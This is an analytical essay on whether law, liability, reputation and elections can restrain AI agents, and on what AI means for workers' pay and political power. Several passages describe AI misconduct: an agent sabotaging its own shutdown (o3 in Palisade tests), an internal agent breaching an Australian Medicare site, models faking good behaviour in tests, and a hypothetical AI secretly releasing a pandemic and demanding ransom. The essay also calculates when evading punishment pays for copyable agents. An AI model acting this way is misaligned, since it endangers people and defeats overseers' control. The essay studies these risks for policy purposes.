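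It also helps if following the rule requires little sacrifice. The average voter gives up very little by leaving the dukes their estates. If people's needs took up 10% of an economy's energy and the economy then grew a thousandfold, the same needs would take up only 0.01%. AIs might then give up almost nothing by respecting people's rights. But the relative sacrifice would be largest early in that growth, when people still used a noticeable share of the energy, and some goods, such as land on Earth, wouldn't become more plentiful.

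Finally, the rule would have to pass from each generation of AI to the next. If every handover has the same independent chance k of preserving it, its chance of surviving n handovers is

k^n

The rule needs about a 99.9% chance of surviving each handover to have a 90% chance of surviving a hundred. A hundred human generations take roughly 2,500 years. A 90-day wait between models would allow at most four AI generations a year, and at that rate a hundred handovers would take 25 years.

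The formula is too pessimistic if people, or other AIs, can restore a rule after it lapses. New Zealand did this with the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1975, parliament set up a tribunal to investigate breaches of the treaty, and in 1995 the Crown apologised to the Waikato-Tainui tribes for confiscating their land and agreed to a settlement worth 170 million New Zealand dollars. The settlement was worth far less than the land and came more than 130 years after the confiscation law. Still, a promise made in 1840 regained some force long after the balance of power behind it had gone.

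Māori had pressed the government to honour the treaty by petitioning, suing and marching on the capital, and they had held seats in parliament since 1867. People who had lost the power to restrain AI could revive a broken promise this way only if the AIs had left them something like those seats and still felt bound by what was decided there.

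## Whether law can restrain agents that lack human motives and can be copied

People often keep promises that nobody could force them to keep. In December 2024, Barnett and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in the comments under Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* about whether AI agents would do the same. They disagreed mainly about why people behave themselves.

### Why people don't plan crimes

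Barnett had written that AIs without legal rights have good reason to deceive people, and that granting them rights would weaken that reason. Byrnes replied that, by the same logic, we could stop burglars from sneaking about at night by handing them our money. In his view, a competent AI will look for deceptive plans whenever it wants something that others don't want it to have. If the law forbids AIs to own property, some will look for a way around the ban, and if it lets them own property but forbids them to stockpile weapons, the ones that want weapons will look for a way around that.

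Barnett answered that people mostly behave because laws and customs make it in their interest to cooperate. Byrnes thinks this gets the reason wrong. The idea of committing theft or murder never occurs to him, so he never has to decide that the risk is too high. He argues that almost everyone cares a great deal about looking good to the people they respect, so following custom feels right. He believes this wish is inborn, and he sees no reason to expect it in powerful AIs.

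Barnett attributes the same behaviour to experience. People seldom plan frauds because frauds usually fail, and when a way of cheating works, it spreads. Students began using ChatGPT to cheat because it worked, and he expects schools to change their rules until it stops working. He thinks inborn motives are mostly physical, such as preferring a room at 20°C to one at 10°C. Nobody is born respecting contracts; societies adopted them because they helped people cooperate, and people only later came to feel that breaking one was wrong. Barnett expects rational AIs that face similar problems to develop similar motives.

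Parking in New York offers a partial test. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore their parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (2007), by the economists Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel, found that Kuwait's diplomats had more than 200 unpaid tickets each, while Norway's and Sweden's had none. When the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic plates, violations fell by about 98%. So enforcement works quickly, as Barnett would expect, and the gap between countries suggests that people learn which rules to take seriously. But the Norwegians obeyed even when they faced no penalty, which is hard to explain if people follow rules only when they benefit from doing so. Byrnes can also accept that people learn their customs, since he claims only that the wish to fit in, which makes them want to learn, is inborn.

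This matters because the police and the courts depend on most officials being honest. Byrnes thinks about 1% of people are sociopaths, who don't care about the rules for their own sake, and that the other 99% keep them in check. Suppose a bribery case needs an honest police officer, prosecutor and judge. If 99% of people are honest, all three will be honest about 97% of the time. If only 1% are, all three will be honest in about one case in a million. Selfish officials might still do their jobs if someone would punish them otherwise, but whoever did the punishing would be just as selfish. Byrnes thinks anyone designing laws for such a society would have to treat every participant as a possible thief, as cryptocurrency designers do.

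### The pandemic and the ransom

Byrnes's main example is an AI working on a contract with people who are managing their side badly. If they fell ill and died, the AI could double its wealth. It can't fall ill itself, and if it secretly started a pandemic, it would have a 40% chance of being caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up on average with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. An AI that cared only about its average wealth would take the gamble.

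Barnett had relied on Fearon's argument that rational parties can usually find a settlement they both prefer to a fight. Byrnes points out that the settlement here is a ransom. People would gladly pay an AI to call off a pandemic, and the AI would gladly take the money. But an AI that could profit from a secret attack may be unable to threaten one openly, and once people had paid, it or another AI could soon come back and ask for far more. Byrnes argues that the terms get worse as people have less to offer and less power to fight back, until the AIs offer them a painless death in return for not resisting, which could still be better for both sides than a war.

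Barnett doubts that an AI would start a pandemic while people still control most of the physical world, because the pandemic would cause a recession and the survivors would retaliate. Later, he thinks people would matter too little to be worth attacking, and he expects them to be richer even after paying ransoms. His near-term argument is reasonable, but it depends on people being able to identify the AI responsible and do something to it that it wants to avoid. Byrnes adds that a tiny fraction of AIs willing to take the risk would be enough to start a pandemic.

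### The arithmetic of punishment

Suppose an offence brings an agent a gain G if nobody catches it. If somebody does, with chance p, the agent loses the gain and suffers a further loss L. On average the offence is worth

(1 − p) × G − p × L

to the agent. Let G be 10 and L be 40, in units of whatever the agent is pursuing, such as paperclips. If the police catch 30% of offenders, the offence is worth 7 − 12 = −5 and the agent does better to behave. If they catch only 10%, it is worth 9 − 4 = +5. The agent breaks even when p equals G ÷ (G + L), which here is 20%.

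So far this works for a selfish person as well as for an AI. But suppose 1,000 copies of the agent all pursue the same goal, and the police switch off the one that broke the law. The other 999 carry on, so the loss to the goal is only a thousandth of 40, or 0.04.

| | Worth of the offence if p = 30% | Worth if p = 10% | Police must catch more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent (L = 40) | −5 | +5 | 20% |
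| One of 1,000 copies (L = 0.04) | about +7 | about +9 | 99.6% |

Better policing would hardly help, since almost no police force catches 99.6% of offenders. A harsher sentence for the guilty copy wouldn't help much either, because switching it off is already the most the police can do. Gangs do something similar when they send a courier they can easily replace, but a courier usually wants to avoid prison.

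Copying can also work against the offender. If the copies share a fault, one offence is evidence about all of them, and their maker may be able to withdraw them all at once. If each offence had a 10% chance of being discovered, the chance of discovering at least one of 22 offences would be 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%. A large group would have to be very careful if a single discovery led to the withdrawal of every copy. But the threat depends on people's willingness to carry it out. If the same model did the accounts for ten thousand businesses, the authorities might hesitate to withdraw it over a theft by one copy.

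Withdrawing every copy of an AI deters the copies only if they care about one another's success. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins. If Betty doesn't care about her sister and the police always arrest the sister, Betty has no reason to stop committing crimes. If the twins want the same thing and don't mind which of them gets it, one can confess to the other's crimes, or give the other her savings before a court seizes them. A court therefore has to punish the offender to deter selfish twins, but both twins to deter devoted ones.

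It is hard for a court to tell which kind of twins AI copies resemble. Two copies of one model might work together on some tasks and compete on others, for instance if one is told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. *The Pando Problem* compares AI to a grove of aspens whose trunks look like separate trees but have the same genes. Whether the grove counts as one tree depends on why someone is asking, and for deterrence the relevant question is whose losses the agent tries to avoid.

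Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model, sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of the first 100 trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in their instructions that the computer held their only copy. This suggests that some models behave as if shutdown were less of a loss when a copy survives. The evidence is thin, because small changes in wording can affect a model's behaviour for other reasons.

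### Making people pay

The law could instead punish a person or company. The law firm Jones Walker describes a proposal by the scholars Gervais and Nay to attribute an AI's conduct to its developers, deployers or users without treating the AI as a legal person. A court would then not have to determine the AI's motives or how many copies of it exist.

The law still has to identify the right people to hold responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI visits because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and the others report that they followed their instructions. The user or any of the companies may have been careless. Anita Srinivasan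 (2026) argues that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent, although many systems already split a request into parts and pass them to agents from different companies.

Even when the court identifies the owner, Arbel and colleagues think that punishing only the owner would often fail. The owner may be bankrupt, abroad or dead. More often, the owner couldn't have known what the agent would do. They write that it would be absurd to hold Walmart liable for an employee's murderous rampage and let the employee go, since the employee knew the plan and could easily have dropped it.

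The comparison is fair for a company that only uses an agent, but weaker for the company that made it. Walmart can't rewrite its employees' characters, whereas a developer can retrain a model and replace every copy it runs. So if agents can be copied, it makes sense to put much of the liability on developers, who have the most power to change all the copies together. This won't work for models that people have already downloaded, or for faults that nobody knows how to train away. And fining a developer for a fault it couldn't have found or fixed gives it a reason to build less, which the public may or may not want.

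### Giving AIs something to lose

Arbel and colleagues would also make the agents themselves liable, through an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. People own an A-corp and AIs run it. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. A public register lists its owners and a cryptographic key. The AI in charge holds the matching private key and can give other agents limited passes, for example to spend up to $100, or to read some settings without changing them. A bank that receives an order checks the pass against the register, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Anything an agent does with a valid pass counts as the A-corp's act, so the A-corp can't avoid liability by arguing that a subordinate agent disobeyed.

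The proposal cleverly spares courts from having to work out which AIs share a goal. Agents need computing power to do anything, and the A-corp holds the money that buys it. If a manager gave full access to an agent with different goals, that agent would soon empty the account, so the manager has good reason to give full access only to agents that share its goals. A-corps that choose badly go bankrupt. Arbel and colleagues expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent, however many copies are inside it. If all 1,000 copies depend on one account, a court that seizes it sets back their shared goal by 40 again, instead of 0.04.

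But the copies could open 1,000 accounts. Arbel and colleagues answer that each A-corp costs money to set up, and that AT&T hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries. That is only partly reassuring, because people do split companies to avoid paying for accidents. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a New York case from 1966, a pedestrian hit by a taxi sued the man behind the company that owned it. He allegedly owned shares in ten such companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that splitting the fleet this way wasn't enough to make him personally liable. An AI that could fill in the forms itself would find splitting even cheaper.

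An A-corp also can't lose more than it has. If the A-corp in the example had only 5, L could be at most 5, and the offence would be worth 7 − (0.3 × 5) = +5.5 even with a 30% chance of detection. Regulators could require minimum capital or insurance, as they do for banks and drivers. The human owners could undermine this requirement by taking the profits out as dividends, leaving the AI little to lose. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that owners of successful A-corps might let the AIs spend some of the money on their own goals.

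*One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (Pearson, 2026) reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, went further in June and offered AIs a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional. Yuval Noah Harari objected that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would presumably do anything to avoid it, and that it has no money to lose or body to imprison. An A-corp would give the AI some money to lose, but Harari's worry about bankruptcy remains, because an agent about to lose everything has little reason to fear a fine.

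Reputation might deter some misconduct at lower cost than courts. In *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Filan points out that going to court over a stolen phone can cost more than the phone, and that companies often treat customers well because they fear bad publicity. Salib agrees that reputation matters but thinks it works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly. Reputation also depends on a name that the offender can't easily drop. An agent that could reappear as a new copy with a new name would have no reputation to protect, so a register would be useful even if nobody went to court.

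Arbel and colleagues think registration will eventually have to be compulsory, because some people can't check an AI's credentials, such as a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car, and others, such as money launderers, don't want to. They would require businesses to verify an agent before dealing with it, as banks already verify their customers. They also consider the possibility that an AI might behave well for years, build up wealth and then turn on people. They reply that its assets would at least be visible to a court, and that other A-corps that had profited from the legal order would help to defend it. Visibility is a real advantage, but the help depends on the other A-corps not sharing the hostile AI's goals, which is doubtful if many of them run copies of the same model.

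### Training AIs to obey the law

An agent that cared about the law would obey it even with no chance of being punished. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, describes a proposal called Law-Following AI, under which developers would design agents to refuse illegal orders. One difficulty is that the law gives duties to persons, and AIs aren't persons. O'Keefe compares telling an AI to follow the law with saying that "cows should follow the law". He proposes giving AI agents legal duties without making them persons.

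This would bring back conscience, the mechanism that Byrnes thinks everything else depends on. If it worked, a developer could give the same conscience to a million copies at once, which no school or church has been able to do with people. But it could also fail in all of them at once. Suppose that raising a child to be law-abiding and training a model to be law-abiding both succeed 99% of the time. A city of a million people will then have about 10,000 offenders, and everyone else can help to catch them. A million copies of one model will have a 99% chance of including no offenders and a 1% chance of all being offenders. The average number of offenders is the same, but police forces and courts are set up to deal with 10,000, not a million. Using several different models would help if they didn't share the same flaws.

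This also bears on Barnett's view. Developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, then reward them for behaving well, so the models may pick up human norms without the inborn wish that Byrnes describes. It is hard to tell from good behaviour in tests whether they accept those norms or only display them, because a model that displayed them only to pass the tests would behave the same way.

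### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent working on a question about medical spending broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of documents released in parliament, and from news reports of the announcement.

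| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the site | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency in charge | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the site | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
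| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had obtained patients' records or personal information. Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, nevertheless said the company had taken "way too long" to tell the government. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were also potentially at risk.

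OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The Australian agency learned of it only from OpenAI's email, so detection depended on the company that would take the blame. By then, punishing the agent would have achieved little, because its task had presumably ended weeks earlier and switching off a copy of the model would not have changed anyone's future behaviour.

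Australia therefore concentrated on the company. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. One recommendation is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Another is to develop options for a "failure to prevent" offence. The government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and hopes to introduce a law in 2027.

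A failure-to-prevent offence suits AI agents well. Many crimes require someone to have intended the act, and OpenAI says nobody intended this one. Australia already has such an offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, and a company can defend itself by showing it had adequate procedures. A similar law for AI wouldn't require a court to decide what an agent wanted or which copy committed the act.

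The reporting duty would shorten only part of the delay. California's frontier AI law already sets a 15-day limit for reporting critical safety incidents. A similar limit in Australia, counted from 12 August, would have cut the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email roughly in half, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before that.

Penalties may also discourage honesty. Suppose a company that reports a breach pays a fine of 10 million dollars, while one that hides it has a 20% chance of being caught. A company that cared only about money would report the breach only if the penalty for hiding it were above 10 ÷ 0.2 = 50 million dollars. So a government that raises the fine for breaches has to raise the penalty for concealment by five times as much, or find another way to learn about breaches, such as letting outsiders inspect the company's records.

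Any new law will also have to cover models that are not yet on sale. According to Information Age, the agent in the Medicare breach was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so rules that applied only to products on sale would not have covered it.

Australia's response gives the coexistence argument some support. The damage seems to have been small, the government reacted within weeks of learning about it, and its proposals address the problem that occurred. But this was an easy case in one respect, because the company admitted what had happened. An agent running on someone's private computers would have had no security team to report it.

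### Agents that work in groups

Byrnes's example of the honest officials assumes that members of a group monitor one another. People don't always do this. When a crowd watches an accident, for example, everyone may assume that somebody else has called an ambulance. Agents that split a job could fail in the same way if each assumed that another had checked the work.

An old remedy is to make one member of the group responsible, which is partly why ships have captains and building sites have safety officers. Arbel and colleagues expect the AI in charge of an A-corp to audit its subordinates, because their mistakes would cost it money. This remedy assumes that whoever is in charge wants the group to follow the rules. An agent that is careless because it thinks others are checking is much easier to fix than one that wants to do harm.

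Agents can also do harm together when each serves its own user well. Suppose ten fishing boats can each catch 10 tonnes a year without emptying a lake. An agent working for all ten will keep the total catch to 100 tonnes. An agent working for one boat has reason to take 12, because the boat's owner gets all the extra fish and bears only a tenth of the damage. If every agent does this, the lake can end up empty without any agent disobeying its user or breaking a law.

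Fishing villages often solve this problem with quotas and neighbours' disapproval. Agents could follow quotas, but disapproval would restrain them only if they minded it. A single agent working for all the boats would avoid the problem, but it would concentrate a great deal of power, which Dickens hopes to prevent by giving everyone their own AI.

### Good behaviour and limited ability

The AI systems of 2026 did far less harm than Byrnes fears powerful ones would do. They may have picked up something like a conscience, or they may not yet be able to do much more harm.

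Good behaviour by systems of limited ability can't settle the matter, since they may simply be unable to commit serious offences. More capable agents will be able to gain more from an offence and will probably be better at hiding it, which raises G and lowers p. In the single-agent example, if the penalty stays the same, doubling G to 20 and halving p from 30% to 15% raises the expected value of an offence from −5 to +11.

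## Whether citizens keep their influence when their work is no longer needed

Rules for AI agents protect people only while governments are willing to enforce them. Governments have practical reasons to do so today, because they depend on people's work and taxes. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will remove those reasons, while Goldstein and Salib think elections can keep governments responsive even if it does. Part of this disagreement is about economics, since people who could still earn good money would keep some influence anyway.

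### What an hour of teaching would earn

Suppose a machine can produce 1,000 reports or 100 lessons in an hour, and a person can produce 1 report or 5 lessons. If an hour of machine time costs $1,000, machines can supply reports at $1 each and lessons at $10 each, and the person can't charge more than that. She could earn $1 an hour writing reports or $50 an hour teaching, so she teaches, and makes a decent living even though the machine produces lessons 20 times as fast.

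If the price of a machine-hour falls to $1, a lesson sells for one cent and her hour earns $0.05. In general she earns

m × h ÷ k

where m is the price of a machine-hour, h is the number of lessons she can give in an hour and k is the number the machine can give. Comparative advantage tells her to teach in both cases, but it doesn't tell her whether she can live on it. *On comparative advantage and AGI* makes the same point about jobs in general. No law of economics guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want one, or pay above any particular level.

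Five cents an hour may be less terrible than it sounds, because everything the machines make has become cheaper too. At either price, an hour's pay buys 5 lessons or 50 reports, and she could have written only one report herself in that hour. But she also needs things that don't get cheaper. If food, rent and electricity cost her $30 a day, eight hours of teaching will cover them only while a machine-hour costs at least $75. Her bills could even rise while her pay falls, because the owners of the machines also need land and electricity.

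### Competing with machines for electricity

As with the AI that searched for prime numbers, the result depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose only electricity limits the number of machines, and each machine uses 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) an hour. Competition will then push the price of an hour of machine work down to the price of 10 kWh. The teacher does a twentieth as much in an hour as a machine, so she earns enough to buy 0.5 kWh, or 4 kWh for an eight-hour day. An average American home uses about 29 kWh a day. A higher electricity price wouldn't change how much she could buy, since her pay would rise with it. More efficient machines would leave her worse off. If a machine used 5 kWh an hour, her day's work would buy only 2 kWh.

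If chips are scarce instead, owners can charge far more for a machine-hour than the electricity costs. If a machine-hour sells for the price of 1,000 kWh, an hour of her work buys 50 kWh, enough to run the house for most of two days.

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) based his optimism on this second case. He accepted that AI might become better than people at everything, but argued that people could still have well-paid jobs if something limited AI without limiting them. He thought the most likely limit was computing power. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggested to him that electricity isn't the main obstacle to making more chips.

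Many readers thought Smith was promising good jobs. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he stressed that he had called them possible, not guaranteed. He notes that horses were still good at pulling things after the car arrived, but people found better uses for the city land and labour that horses needed. He also notes that farm businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. His case for good jobs therefore depends partly on politics. He favours laws that would stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy people need, and he expects most governments to act before people starve.

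### What happens when the last task goes

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, modelled how pay changes as machines take over one task after another. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can. In their model, tasks depend on one another. For example, if machines can make bricks but only people can lay them, cheap bricks lead to more building, which raises bricklayers' pay. Once machines can lay bricks too, bricklayers earn no more than it would cost to replace them with machines.

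Automation therefore raises pay at first and lowers it later. Investment pushes the other way, because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. The outcome depends on which is faster, and on whether any human tasks remain. These are the results of their simulations:

| Scenario | Tasks left for people | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take about 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Always some | Rises, with the economy growing about 2% a year |
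| Machines take every task within 20 years | None | Rises slightly, then collapses before the last task goes |
| Machines take every task within 5 years | None | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Machines take many tasks at once, then few | Always some | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |
| Same as the first row, but the economy also needs a fixed resource such as land | Always some | Peaks after about 10 years, then falls |

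The last row is the most worrying, because pay falls even though people always have tasks that machines can't do. The fixed resource receives only 10% of income in that simulation, but its scarcity eventually limits investment, and automation then outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh also consider a society that reserves some jobs for people, such as judge or priest. If there are enough of these jobs, pay can keep rising even when machines could do everything.

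The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will be able to do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power will keep growing. He expects machines to do essential work too, such as growing food, because if only people grew it, a shortage would eventually hold back everything else. He expects people to keep some less essential work, perhaps in hospitality or live performance, but nobody would pay them more than it would cost to have a machine do it.

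Restrepo is more optimistic about total pay. He argues that as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. Otherwise, some of them could do better by setting up a zone without AI and working in the old way. But his pre-AGI economy has no computing power at all. Similarly, in Korinek and Suh's basic model, pay when machines do every task equals pay when they did none. Pay could therefore stay above Restrepo's minimum and still fall far below its peak. People who moved to the AI-free zone would also need land and energy, and they would have to compete with everyone else for both.

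Smith also argues that AI's time will become ever more valuable as society grows richer, which would let people charge more for theirs. In Restrepo's model, the price of computing power settles at a constant level and pay settles with it, while the economy keeps growing. Labour's share of income can't exceed

H ÷ (Q + H)

where Q is the machines' computing power and H is the amount it would take to replace everyone's work. If Q equals H, workers receive at most half of all income. If Q is 99 times H, they receive at most 1%. They might be comfortable on that 1%, but they would have very little to withhold from anyone. As Restrepo puts it, "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse."

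### American pay in late 2026

The United States still needs workers. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay had risen 3% over the year while prices had risen 3.7%, so an hour's work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

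Workers are also getting a smaller share of income. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which pay and benefits make up less than half of US income. Another official measure was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*.

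Most of this fall came before modern AI. The Federal Reserve official Michael Barr said in November that labour's share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and started falling in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that it has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. AI may have contributed to the latest drop of one or two percentage points, but it can't explain the earlier fall of about ten.

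Low unemployment is also consistent with Restrepo's model, in which people can keep working while their share of income shrinks towards zero. To test the model, we would need to see what happens to pay in jobs that AI can do completely, and few such jobs exist yet.

### A thousand backers or five million

If people's work did lose its value, they would still have their votes. Goldstein and Salib rely on the theory that explained why a mayor who needs 5,001 supporters builds roads. In general, a ruler will prefer a public good, such as clean water, to cash handouts if

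v > B ÷ W

where v is what the public good is worth to each backer, B is the budget and W is the number of backers she needs. If she has $100 million and needs 5 million backers, clean water worth $60 to each of them beats $20 in cash. If she needs only 1,000, she can give them $100,000 each.

This formula does not depend on whether the backers have jobs. Goldstein and Salib take the extreme case in which one private company owns all the AI that does the work. A politician could then easily win votes by promising to tax the company heavily, or to seize it and share the proceeds. They also reply to the fear that companies will stop producing for people who have no wages, arguing that people will remain the economy's main customers if the government gives them enough money.

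That works in principle, but it could take a great deal of money. In the earlier example, household spending stayed at 80 euros while company spending grew from 20 to 349 euros over 30 years. To bring households back to 80% of all spending, the government would have to give them about 263 euros, or three quarters of what companies spend. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a government that used to need people's taxes would now be paying their living costs, which would give it leverage over them.

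The formula also treats W as fixed. A ruler who could choose W would rather need 1,000 backers than 5 million, and so would the company's owners. So we need to know why people with power ever agreed to share it, and what stops them from taking it back.

### Why the rich shared the vote

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that elites extend the vote because they fear revolution and can't make a believable promise of future redistribution any other way.

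In a hypothetical country that produces 100 units a year, the rich take 80 and the poor 20. In most years, the poor are too disorganised to revolt. In about one year in ten, a war or a bad harvest brings them together, and a revolt would have a 70% chance of succeeding. It would also destroy 40% of the economy, leaving 60 units a year for the winners, so the poor would get an average of 0.7 × 60 = 42 units a year from revolting.

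The rich could promise to share more, but the poor know that the promise will lapse when the danger passes. Even if the rich gave up everything in each dangerous year, the poor would average only 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 a year, so they do better to revolt while they can. If the rich give them the vote instead, the poor can set taxes every year, not just in the dangerous ones. Suppose that brings their share to 45. The poor prefer this to a revolution, and so do the rich, who keep 55 instead of an expected 0.3 × 60 = 18.

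Britain fits the story fairly well. Parliament extended the vote in 1832 after serious riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to make revolution unnecessary. But elites may have had other reasons. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that many members of the British elite wanted better public services, such as sewers, and expected politicians to spend less on favours for a few if they had more voters to please. This reason could still apply without a threat of revolution, provided the elite still needed the same services as everyone else.

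If AI lowered the chance of a successful revolt from 70% to 5%, a revolution would be worth only 3 a year to the poor. They already get 20 without the vote, so the rich would not need to offer it. In a country that is already a democracy, the rich would gain 25 a year by taking the vote away. They would let people keep the vote only if a coup would cost them more than that in strikes, resistance and lost trade.

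If AI did all the work, the poor would have no wages, and their whole income of 45 would come from taxes on the rich. The rich would then gain 45 a year by ending democracy, instead of 25. A coup would probably also be easier, because nobody could go on strike to stop it, and easier still if the rich no longer needed soldiers who might refuse to take part.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that governments will become so secure. They point out that new technology might give ordinary citizens powerful weapons, giving rulers more to fear. I don't expect this to help voters much, since a weapon that lets one person threaten a city gives a fanatic as much leverage as a majority. They also suggest that AIs with their own goals might come into conflict with rulers and want a share of the wealth. Such AIs might be useful allies for people, but they would have no obvious reason to demand a share for anyone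 else.

### The comparison with oil states

Kulveit and colleagues expect a government funded mainly by AI profits to behave like an oil-rich rentier state, which can use its revenue to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups.

Goldstein and Salib think this misreads rentier state theory. The economist Hazem Beblawi, whose 1987 definition they use, counted a country as a rentier state only if most of the rent came from abroad and few of its people were involved in producing it. Taxes on AI companies at home wouldn't qualify. The owners could shut down production or refuse to pay, much as workers can strike, so the government would still depend on citizens.

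This is a fair point about the definition, but the citizens with leverage would be the owners. Someone who lives on a government payment has nothing to shut down. Goldstein and Salib reply that redistribution could make ownership of AI much broader. Shares would preserve citizens' leverage better than monthly payments, because a government can stop a payment more easily than it can confiscate property. But people would need to get the shares while their votes still counted. Beblawi's definition would still cover some possible AI economies, such as a small country that lived on fees from hosting foreign companies' data centres.

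Goldstein and Salib's best example is Norway, which has enormous oil wealth and a very responsive government. Norway was already a democracy when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, so it shows that oil needn't destroy an established democracy. It is a weaker guide to a world without work, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and money from the country's oil fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending. Taxes, many of them on work and purchases, pay for much of the rest.

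Kuwait comes closer. Oil provides most of the government's revenue, and foreigners, who can't vote, do most of the work in private companies. Citizens receive free healthcare, and many have government jobs. They also had an elected parliament that could question ministers, but in May 2024 the emir suspended it for up to four years. Kuwaitis remained much richer than most people in the world. This suggests that a government can look after its citizens well without giving them secure political power.

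Two cases can't settle the question, but political scientists have compared many more. Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those which depended more on oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that these countries might have been undemocratic for older reasons. They followed countries over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no sign that greater reliance on oil and minerals made them more authoritarian. In 2014, Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data. They agreed that oil might have done little harm before the 1970s, but found that it had hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. They attribute this to many governments having taken control of oil income that foreign companies used to keep.

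If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who receives the money. That supports Goldstein and Salib's view that privately owned AI is safer for democracy than government-owned AI. But the research is mainly about how oil helps dictatorships last, and there is less evidence that it brings down established democracies, so the comparison with oil states is less alarming for rich democracies than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. However, even an oil state needs people to run its ministries and police its streets, and a state with advanced AI might not.

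### Losing the power to strike

British coal miners show what can happen to a group that loses its economic leverage. When they went on strike in early 1974, coal was so short that the government had already limited most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister called an election and lost power. When miners struck again in 1984, the government had stockpiled coal at power stations. The miners went back to work a year later without an agreement. Most of their pits later closed and they lost their jobs, though they could still vote.

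Pensioners are an even better example for Goldstein and Salib. They can't strike and are unlikely to revolt, yet politicians in many democracies are very careful not to upset them because so many of them vote. People who lose the power to strike can therefore keep the vote, at least while many others would defend elections.

People can lose the vote quickly when nobody with enough power defends it, as happened in Louisiana. The US constitution had protected Black men's right to vote since 1870, but in 1898 the state adopted literacy and property tests that exempted most white men. The number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, and the federal government did nothing effective to stop it.

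This case also fits poorly with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because Louisiana's landowners depended heavily on Black workers. Being needed didn't protect those workers, who had little freedom to withhold their labour. So governments can ignore people whose work is essential, and can also serve people who do no work. In each of these cases, the vote depended on someone being both able and willing to enforce it. Today the people who enforce it include millions of soldiers, officials and ordinary workers. If AI replaced most of them, voters would depend on whoever controlled the AI.

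### Votes that anyone can copy

If AI agents became parties with their own interests, some people would want to give them the vote. Goldstein and Salib warn that people could then use computing power to buy elections. How serious this risk is depends on how cheaply AI voters could be made. An AI's maker could produce voters quickly and choose their opinions, whereas parents take eighteen years to raise a voter and can't be sure how their child will vote.

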